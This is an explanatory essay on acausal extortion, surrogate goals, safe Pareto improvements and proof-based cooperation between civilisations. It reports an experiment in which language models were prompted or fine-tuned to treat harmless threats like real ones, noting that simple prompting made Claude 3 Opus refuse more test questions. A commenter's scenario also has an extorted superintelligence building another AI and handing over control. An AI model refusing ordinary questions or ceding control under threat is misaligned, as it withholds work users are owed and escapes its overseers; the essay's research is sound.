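Present-day humans should be very poor targets, mainly because, unlike advanced civilisations, they cannot predict a superintelligence well. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for anxious readers of LessWrong, argues that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from modelling it closely enough to make a specific deal with it, which its author would not try without at least a planet-sized brain.

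People cannot tell a real commitment from a bluff, as Yudkowsky argued about the basilisk, and the threatener gains nothing by punishing anyone, even if some have given in out of fear. People also cannot work out what the threatener wants. One AI might punish everyone who failed to help create it, while a rival might punish everyone who did, so fear of punishment gives no clear reason to help or to refuse.

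*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted by a worried newcomer to LessWrong, tries to get around these arguments. It imagines an alien with an obedient superintelligence that simulates humans in detail. The alien finds someone who has thought of this possibility and threatens to torture copies of them unless they do as it wishes. The human now has to model only an alien of roughly human ability, not a superintelligence, but still has to know what the alien wants and whether it would keep its word. The superintelligence tells only the alien what is going on.

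The newcomer's better point is that rival demands would not cancel exactly, because many agents with different final goals would want similar things along the way, such as resources. Suppose the chance of punishment is one in a million for refusing some act and 0.9 in a million for doing it. If the punishments are equally bad, doing the act reduces the risk by one in ten million. That reduction is worth paying $1 for only if avoiding the punishment is worth more than $10 million.

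Someone can always imagine a punishment bad enough to exceed that figure. The same reasoning would have you give your money to any stranger who described large enough stakes, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ignorance alone therefore does not show that the threats cancel out. The argument about bluffing is stronger because it explains why the punishment would serve no purpose.

The newcomer also worries that humans cannot commit to refusing with complete certainty, so some of a person's many copies might give in. But refusal does not have to be certain, because an extortionist loses overall if too few targets comply. If punishment takes few resources, fewer targets need to comply for the extortionist to gain, but some still must.

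No one has measured any of these probabilities. In one online discussion, a worried participant put the chance that their response would make a significant difference at more than one in a thousand, while another guessed about one in ten billion. There is a good argument, based on how threats work, that humans are not targets.

Refusal may not keep working after people build advanced AI. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats probably do not work between humans and AIs, but worries that a superintelligence could model others well enough to receive one. If it learned how to respond from humans, it might be no better than they are at resisting. An extortionist could then demand that it build another AI to serve the extortionist and hand over control.

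### Distress about the topic

Some people have found these ideas very frightening. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the moderators of LessWrong hear about once a month from a new user worried about Roko's basilisk or something similar. Explanations often fail to reassure these users, because they think of an unaddressed exception or fear that they have misunderstood the answer. The author has talked to several of them and thinks many are caught in a loop where seeking reassurance keeps the anxiety going.

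The guide advises people to stop trying to settle every detail and turn their attention to other things. It recommends sleep, regular meals, time with friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if that is all someone can manage. It also suggests asking a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two time-limited conversations, preferably face to face, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on.

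For persistent or intrusive worry, the author recommends a therapist and suggests asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression, which the author guesses is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. The author does not know what works best, but knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives without worrying about extortion.

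## Can an agent make carried-out threats harmless?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats target something whose loss does no real harm. It is meant to limit the damage when the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. It doesn't stop anyone from making threats, and the agent may still give in to them.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar. Baumann coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). He imagines an agent that faces death threats and makes itself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist who wants the agent's money can then threaten to make the sphere, and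 nobody dies if the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat.

### Burning $100 instead of spending it on hostile advertising

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead.

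Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and that the advertisements would cost him $1,000 (these figures are invented).

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | +$300 | −$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice earns an average of $140 from either threat. Bob loses an average of $580 if she threatens to advertise, but only $180 if she threatens to burn money. The $400 difference comes entirely from cases where the agent refuses. Bob still loses his market whenever the agent gives in. Baumann also warns that extortion could make a malicious agent more powerful.

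Bob should respond to both threats in the same way. If he took threats to burn money less seriously, Alice would go back to threatening to advertise. If he took them more seriously, threatening him would become more profitable. Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it avoids both problems. He adds that if adopting the goal made threats less profitable, a threatener might punish Bob for considering it. The threatener would harm Bob's business, because Bob wouldn't yet care about burnt money.

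With a perfectly neutral surrogate goal, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and makes her usual threat, Bob's agent will no longer respond as he would have wanted.

Matching the costs is also hard when Alice knows things Bob doesn't. If a friend at the newspaper lets her run the same campaign for $60, she would rather do that than burn $100. Bob could make his agent treat $60 of burnt money as seriously as the whole campaign, but then all his rivals could pressure him more cheaply. A rival who pays full price for advertising would profit from threatening him if the agent's chance of giving in were above 17%, where before it had to be above 25%. Baumann describes this in *Challenges to implementing surrogate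 goals* as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and weakening one's bargaining position.

### Why the threatener has to believe the goal is real

Alice bases her threat on what she thinks the agent cares about. Bob could pretend that his agent cares about burnt money, but if she saw through this, she would threaten to advertise instead. She would do the same if the goal were real but she doubted it. In that case, Baumann argues, Bob would be no worse off than without a surrogate goal, because his agent would still care about his business and respond as before.

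An agent that already has a surrogate goal has reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of it can use it in a threat. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the surrogate goal before adopting it, or to build an AI with the goal from the start. A threatener with enough computing power could also check for the goal by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

Observing the agent's behaviour is less helpful. Baumann points out that observers can infer that an agent values survival if it often acts to avoid death. But a good surrogate goal should take up no resources when nobody is making threats, so he chose an object that almost never occurs, a platinum sphere. The agent could waste some money guarding against these spheres to prove its sincerity, or its designers could make its goals visible to everyone.

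Yudkowsky objects that an agent might not want to keep a surrogate goal. Once it really cares about platinum spheres, it has reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, but admits that it is unclear how to implement this. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it would take threats against the surrogate seriously if that were the best policy for its original goals.

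### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalises the idea. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play a game so that no party is worse off, however the original game would have gone. In the paper, players delegate a game to representatives whose judgement they trust but cannot predict.

Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach in game G, and let uᵢ represent player i's original preferences. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if it is certain that uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i. The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that a player does better.

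In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to act for it. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it, and whether to raise an army or send only its leader. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

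The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions now act on | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
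| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, there is now a harmless clash in which each country gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because no outcome gets worse.

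Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this result from two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The first assumption can fail if the representatives can make further commitments of their own. The second can fail if names matter, as when two people who cannot communicate both choose the most obvious meeting place.

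Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send its army against another that had given up its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can sustain any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided the original game guarantees each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents.

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that only one side has to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who can commit itself in this way may do better with a surrogate goal than by committing to get its favourite outcome, because the other side may be bound by pride, a sense of fairness or concern for its reputation to resist anything that leaves it worse off. The other side has no such reason to resist a change that leaves it no worse off.

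Later work allows more kinds of changes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets players pay each other. In one version of the contest between two drivers, a crash gives each a payoff of −9. The drivers can use payments and lotteries to replace every payoff x with 0.5x + 2.5, which raises the −9 to −2 and leaves no outcome worse for either. In randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common. Neither method would help civilisations that cannot reach each other.

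### Programs that renegotiate a bad outcome

Players who have beliefs about what the others will do might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because they expect to win without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when such players would accept one in games between programs that read each other's code. It considers renegotiation programs, each of which contains an ordinary program as its default. A renegotiation program works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If another outcome would be better for both players, and the other program proposes the same one, it switches to that outcome.

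In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, and the values are reversed for the second slot. A third slot is worth 1 to each. Each assistant might insist on its employer's favourite because it expects the other to yield. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. If both assistants then renegotiate to the third slot, each employer gets 1 instead.

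But they might also disagree about which improvement to accept, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

They prove that, under certain conditions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least the lowest payoff they would each get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each employer, because even the worse of the first two slots is worth 1 to it. Each player is therefore at least as well off as if it had given in completely.

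The first assistant can offer this minimum and still hope for the first slot. It adds to its set only outcomes that give the second employer 1, which the second employer would get from the first slot anyway, so the offer gives the second assistant no reason to reject that slot.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each program can read the other's code exactly.
- Players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these fallback outcomes.
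- Adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current choice never makes the shared rule pick something worse for anyone.
- A player who would do equally well with or without the fallback outcomes includes them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three worked, has since identified weaknesses in this result. In its research agenda, the center says the program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. Players might also demand more because failure would do less harm, much as insured people may take more risks. For example, an agent that would normally demand 50% of a resource might demand 60% because it expects a safe Pareto improvement to prevent a war. If the other side then refuses to take part, war is more likely than if nobody had thought of such improvements.

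The agenda also describes a version in which two sides agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If the simulated soldiers were conscious, they could suffer in place of real soldiers. A lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war would avoid this, if the two sides could estimate those chances without a detailed simulation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

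### The experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost the company.

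Oesterheld and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model had to decide whether to give in to a threat, usually 20 times per scenario. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told all the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones.

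They compared four methods:

1. Simple prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples until it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way. They tried this only on GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
3. Three-step scaffolding uses separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and decide how to respond. The model sees only the translated threat when it decides, so it cannot dismiss the threat as harmless.
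4. The fourth method is the same, except that they first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

The main score was the squared difference between a model's original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat and its new probability of giving in to the surrogate threat, averaged over the scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Both versions of the three-step method beat simple prompting. GPT-3.5's three-step results are less reliable because the model often refused to translate the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

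A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making threats. A model that cared too much about burnt money might, for example, campaign against an artist who burned banknotes as a protest. In 1,216 further scenarios, the models could prevent money from burning, but nobody was using the burning as a threat. With the three-step method, their behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With simple prompting, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it did not. The behaviour of fine-tuned models changed by about 9 points.

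Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely affected responses to ordinary threats, and also did well on pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. Simple prompting did poorly on ordinary threats and inconsistently on pointless ones. It also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is best overall, because it does nearly as well as fine-tuning on the main score and has fewer side effects.

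All three models are more than two years old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. A more capable model would probably detect and translate threats more reliably. The three-step method might still be harder to use with an agent that remembers earlier steps, because the agent could realise that the translated threat was not the real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that the models it has tried more recently are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

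The experiment also tested only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether the surrogate goal was real or which threat to make. The results show that developers could make some models respond as a surrogate goal requires, but not that anyone would threaten the surrogate.

### When the threat is simulated torture

Published work on surrogate goals mostly concerns threats that the target receives. The discussion below applies the requirements from that work to acausal extortion, where Alice is in another region and never sends the threat. This extension is an inference that no experiment or theorem directly supports.

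Suppose Alice would torture simulated minds for a year if Bob refused her demand. A natural substitute would be to run the same computers for a year on meaningless arithmetic. Bob would adopt a policy of taking this threat as seriously as the threat of torture. If he refused and she carried it out, she would waste the same computing time but nobody would suffer.

Alice could learn of this policy only by predicting it. She might learn from a rough model of Bob's civilisation that it cares about suffering, but probably not that it has an arbitrary dislike of platinum spheres. Wasted computing time is easier to guess, because it is the part of the threat that remains when the victims are removed. A more detailed model would give her a better chance of finding the surrogate, but running it could harm conscious minds. If she missed the surrogate, she would threaten torture as before.

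Baumann says that a surrogate goal can accompany any other defence against extortion, including a policy of refusal, so Bob can have one without being willing to give in often. Refusal fails when threateners misjudge their targets, and a surrogate goal would make those mistakes less harmful. When Alice's predictions were 90% accurate, she punished 9 refusers. They would have lost nothing if they had all had surrogate goals and she had targeted those goals instead.

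The substitute also has to leave Alice as badly off as the torture would. Matching the computing time makes this easier, because both threats then use the same machines for the same time, whatever she pays to run them. But Alice could still lose more by torturing, for example if other civilisations would refuse to trade with a torturer. She would then have reason to switch to meaningless arithmetic, but because she would lose less by carrying out that threat, she could also make threats more often.

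Another difficulty is that many civilisations may care about the same victims. Baumann notes that if each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, an extortionist may prefer to threaten the life they all care about, because that pressures all of them at once. Likewise, torture could pressure every compassionate civilisation that predicted it, whereas threatening one civilisation's own surrogate would pressure only that civilisation. To avoid this, they would all have to choose the same surrogate without communicating, and each might do better with a rarer one that attracted fewer threats.

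For a target like Dave, who fears that he is one of the simulated copies, the surrogate must also not hurt the copies. If they were built to dread meaningless arithmetic, running it in front of them could be another form of torture. They would have to treat the arithmetic as a reason to act, but not suffer when it happened.

A sadistic threatener has no reason to accept a harmless substitute that costs as much as the torture. Suppose the torture costs Alice $500 in computing time, but she would pay $300 to watch it. Its net cost to her is $200, so she would rather carry it out than waste $500 on arithmetic. Bob could care as much about $200 of wasted computing as about the torture, but that would make it cheaper for everyone else to threaten him. Like refusal, a surrogate goal cannot stop a threatener who enjoys the harm enough to inflict it anyway.

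## Could distant civilisations agree on norms against torture and intrusion?

A target can protect itself by refusing threats or adopting surrogate goals, but neither defence stops a civilisation that wants to torture. A norm shared by many civilisations might stop it if the torturer expected to lose the cooperation of all of them. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that distant civilisations could agree on norms by reasoning alone, and that such agreement matters more than trade between any two of them. He wrote partly to reassure people, because several had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blamed the harm on a habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades.

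### Agreeing by proof

In the usual account of acausal trade, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on. Critch says each could instead write an argument about the other. An argument can refer to itself without starting an endless chain, so it takes much less computation.

A simple case is FairBot, a program described in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Critch (2016) extended the theorem to agents with limited resources. He pointed out that such agents can cooperate with opponents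 whose code is quite different from their own, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

James Payor later found a simpler route. Write □x for "there is a proof of x" and ⊢ x for "the system proves x". Payor's lemma says:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it has verified that it will cooperate, it will. By the lemma, if it can be proved that a group will cooperate whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness, then the group will cooperate.

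The proof requires two rules. Necessitation is the rule that if the system proves something, it also proves that a proof of it exists. Distributivity is the rule that if "a implies b" and "a" both have proofs, then "b" has one too.

| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | A true statement follows from any premise |
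| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Step 1 and both rules |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | The lemma's assumption |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy. | Step 4 and necessitation |
| 6 | ⊢ x | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

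Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to three agents, and it works the same way for two. Let A mean that the first civilisation cooperates, B that the second does, and x that both do. Each follows the rule "cooperate if and only if I can prove □x → x". These rules give □(□x → x) → A and □(□x → x) → B, which together imply □(□x → x) → x, the lemma's assumption. Both therefore cooperate without either simulating the other. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

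A defector cannot exploit this rule. The first civilisation cooperates only if it can prove □x → x, and by Löb's theorem it could then also prove x, which includes the claim that the other civilisation cooperates. If the other is going to defect, a reliable proof system will never prove that claim, so the first civilisation defects too.

In the discussion of Critch's theorem, one participant worried that an agent might cooperate just because it had proved that agreement was impossible, since in logic "if there is a proof of x, then x" is true whenever x has no proof. But a consistent system of this kind can never prove that x has no proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do.

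### What would proof spare, and what does it still need?

If civilisations used Oesterheld's ε-grounded program with detailed models of whole societies, a single decision could involve millions of years of simulated experience. Critch's approach uses a six-line argument that involves no simulated experience. If models of people can suffer, this is the main advantage of his approach.

However, the argument assumes that both civilisations follow the rule. Programs can check this by reading each other's code, but a civilisation would have to establish it about strangers, which might require detailed models of them. Proof avoids the chain of simulations within simulations, but perhaps not the first simulation.

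A proof can also be as long as the simulation it replaces. If the only way to show what someone would decide is to work through everything their brain does, the proof will contain the same steps as the simulation, and it is unclear whether writing them out would be any less harmful than running them. A later reviewer of Critch's argument agreed that trading partners would mostly rely on abstract reasoning, but doubted that logical proof was the right model. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond FairBots in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

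Agents that stop searching after a fixed number of steps could also miss a possible agreement. A participant in the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* sketched a version in which two such agents cooperate if both search far enough and both defect otherwise.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes another weakness. Two agents may both be confident that two proof systems are sound, yet fail to cooperate through Löb's theorem because one reasons in the weaker system and the other in the stronger. Any civilisation reasoning about strangers would face a great deal of uncertainty, which Payor's lemma may handle better. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma needs only necessitation and distributivity, which hold in a wide family of logics, whereas Löb's theorem fails in theories where agents are uncertain about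 logic itself.

Agents sometimes cooperate on much weaker evidence than a proof. Filan took part in a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a particular string of characters that signalled cooperation. He thought this didn't quite make sense when considered carefully, but that such shortcuts could be better than nothing for agents with little computing power.

Commenters also disagree about whether reasoning can replace simulation. One compared such reasoning to how people predict much of what societies do by thinking about governments, cultures and economies, without modelling each citizen. Another doubted that useful generalisations exist for every possible civilisation, and expected that trade with arbitrary partners would require a perfectly accurate simulation. The first commenter conceded that this was possible, since some of the stronger arguments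 for such generalisations rest on the physics of our own universe. A third expects civilisations to use both methods. The first few simulations might be worth running even if civilisations relied mostly on reasoning, and an agent could use an estimate wherever a simulated partner would have started its own simulation.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that agents need simulation to deal with those unlike themselves. An agent whose decision mirrors a stranger's can reason about both at once, but otherwise it may have to watch what the stranger does in order to respond. Agreement by proof could therefore leave out the civilisations most willing to torture, because their reasoning may be the least like that of the civilisations hoping to stop them.

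### Producing what many others value

Critch also argues that one-to-one trade is inefficient. A civilisation that makes paperclips for a distant paperclip enthusiast earns one reward at most. If it made something that many civilisations valued, all of them might reward it.

In an invented example, 1,000 civilisations have one unit of resources each. A unit spent on a private goal is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else, while a unit spent on a shared goal is worth 0.1 to every civilisation. Each civilisation gets 1 if all pursue private goals and 100 if all pursue the shared goal. But if only one civilisation switches to the shared goal, it gives up 1 and gets 0.1. It benefits only if at least ten others switch with it.

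Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a similar example. People can spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on "consensium", an imaginary good that everyone values. By trading, they raise each person's utility from 1 to 1,000. Forethought notes that this gain requires people to have both private and shared goals, because if their values converged completely, they would all fund the shared good without trading.

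Applying this to torture requires knowing what distant civilisations value in common. Critch thinks moral philosophers have, very roughly, been working on this question. They consider whether others reflecting on the same question would support a rule. Critch sees a similarity between Payor's lemma and the way this reasoning can settle on an answer. If he is right, relieving suffering is a plausible shared goal.

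The reviewer who doubted the role of proof was also unsure about this step. Human moral philosophy probably reflects human biology and history, and the norms of distant civilisations may depend on facts we have never thought of. The reviewer suggests, for example, that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that we don't know about.

### Embargoes

Each civilisation also helps decide what the others will tolerate. Critch suggests that civilisations could promote some norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, and he calls these refusals embargoes.

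An embargo's success depends on how many civilisations join it and how accurately they predict torture. Suppose a civilisation gains 4 units of value from trade with all its partners, and 2 from torturing simulated minds. If 80% of its partners would refuse to trade with a torturer, and each has a 90% chance of predicting the torture, it loses an average of 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.88 units by torturing. This is more than it gains, so it stops. If only half of its partners join the embargo, the expected loss is 1.8 units, so it carries on. The partners that refuse then lose their own gains from trade without helping any victims.

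Civilisations that don't care about torture would still want to trade with the torturer. Those that do care could refuse to trade with the torturer's partners too, but they would then have to predict whom each civilisation trades with as well as how it behaves.

An embargo on giving in to extortion also depends on how many join it. Simulating suffering may take very few resources, so threats could be worthwhile even if only a handful of targets give in. The norm would therefore have to be almost universal in the cases that matter most.

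One commenter on Critch's argument mentioned a narrower norm, under which cooperators would avoid doing whatever another cooperator considers worst, and might prevent others from doing it. This would rule out torture aimed at a compassionate civilisation, but only if that civilisation was one of the cooperators.

### Why boundaries?

Critch expects respect for boundaries to be one of the most widely accepted norms. A boundary is a division between an agent and its surroundings that others should cross only with the agent's consent. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. He contrasts the rule that you should ask before entering someone's home with the rule that you should follow this season's fashions. Even a stranger who knew nothing about homes or clothes might work out the rule about homes, because living things and societies cannot survive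 without some control over what crosses their boundaries.

His later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), uses the idea of a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Two people who have to meet in Paris without communicating might both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking a huge variety of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know that each is trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would say it is bad:

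1. Any complex society needs stable expectations about who controls which resources, and stealing undermines them.
2. It is hard to describe a flourishing civilisation whose norm is that stealing is good, since its members would have to spend so much on guarding everything.
3. This contrast is simple enough for very different minds to notice.
4. Each civilisation can expect the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the obvious answer.

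The same reasoning applies at larger scales, so Critch thinks civilisations would also call it bad to invade another civilisation for its resources. He claims only that civilisations could recognise this norm, not that they would endorse or obey it. For example, a civilisation that steals from others could still say that stealing is bad.

Critch also shows how relying on simple arguments could lead to the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of civilisations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. Judging by the reasons we can follow, we would see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", even though 80% think it is good. This could easily happen with torture. If advanced civilisations had a complicated justification for some painful simulations, we wouldn't find it by looking for simple arguments.

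Commenters objected that even stealing is a less natural example than it looks. One said that some civilisations would agree that stealing from their own group is bad but stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that stealing between groups is just stealing at a larger scale, since the groups may themselves belong to something larger. Another commenter saw no argument that it is bad to steal from civilisations with no causal connection to one's own, but hoped that the norms civilisations learn from dealing with their neighbours would carry over. They thought this more likely if power stays widely distributed than if one company takes over its world. Critch expects people to end up with a broader idea of causation, based on computation, that covers both neighbours and causally unconnected civilisations, though he has not worked it out.

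A reviewer of Critch's earlier argument found the emphasis on boundaries plausible but far from clear, and noted that he had so far produced few convincing mathematical models to support it.

### Consent between parties that never meet

Critch says that civilisations should obtain our consent "in some fashion" before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves, their ideas or their artefacts. If two civilisations can never communicate, each can only predict what the other would agree to, much as a doctor presumes that an unconscious patient would want an operation.

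Predicting whether a particular stranger would consent to being modelled in detail might require a detailed model of them. A civilisation could avoid this circularity by asking which rules civilisations in general would accept. It might conclude, for example, that most would allow strangers to reason about whether they cooperate, but not to build models that contain people or reveal secrets a thief could use. Like Critch's approach, this depends on broad generalisations about civilisations, and a civilisation with unusual wishes would never get the chance to correct them.

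It is also unclear whether prediction crosses a boundary. When someone models a civilisation from a distance, nothing enters its territory. A norm against this kind of intrusion would have to treat a mind's private thoughts as inside its boundary, even when an outsider can deduce them without contact. Critch's example of a mental boundary doesn't cover this, because it concerns someone who lets you influence their beliefs. Critch holds that you should then give them beliefs that are true and helpful.

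He wants the norms to depend on a kind of consent. He advises people to take time to consider whether they want to be influenced by what distant civilisations accept, so that they have a chance to refuse. He also expects a norm against making the rules impossibly hard to discover in the time available, since nearly everyone would prefer to have one.

### Whose boundary does torture cross?

A norm against crossing another civilisation's borders would protect a torturer from interference, because the simulated victim is inside the torturer's territory. The norm would protect the victim only if the victim had its own boundary. Critch describes boundaries as approximate causal separations, but a simulated mind is hardly separated from whoever runs it, since the operator can read and change every part of it.

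His definition of stealing has a similar limit. It covers taking things without permission from agents, or parts of larger systems, that are capable of mutual coordination. A simulated prisoner who can neither reward nor punish anyone might not qualify, so norms that exist because they help powerful parties coordinate may offer that prisoner little protection.

A commenter on Critch's essay described often shutting down an AI coding agent that has gone off track and giving its resources to another. A whole civilisation might work like this, with countless agents serving one central superintelligence. It might consider "stealing" from its agents efficient, or never see it as a moral question. Another commenter replied that little is lost in such shutdowns, because the underlying language model survives, but that this doesn't make them good. Critch asked how often the first commenter intervened,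 because if they did so constantly, it would make more sense to draw the boundary around the commenter and the agents together. That answer is alarming when applied to a tortured mind, because the more completely an operator controls a simulation, the less the simulation counts as a separate agent.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Payor's lemma applies to any statement x. If x means that both civilisations torture their prisoners, and each follows the corresponding rule, both will torture them. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* reads □x → x as a willingness to bring x about once you believe in it, and warns that this is a harmful kind of fatalism when x is bad.

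Tennenholtz had already proved a more general result in 2004, which Cooper and colleagues cite as the folk theorem for program equilibrium. Programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. (Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results of this kind because the first ones circulated before anybody published them.)

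In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose opponent always defects can secure 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it is one possible equilibrium. In another, the second player always cooperates and the first defects 60% of the time. The first player then gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 on average, and the second gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The second player accepts this because the first player's program would defect if the second used any other program, leaving the second with at most 1.

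Suppose that "cooperating" means torturing a million simulated minds because the other civilisation wants it. If the two civilisations' payoffs are the same as before, mutual torture is still an equilibrium. The theorem guarantees a minimum payoff only to the players, who submit the programs, so it does not protect the victims.

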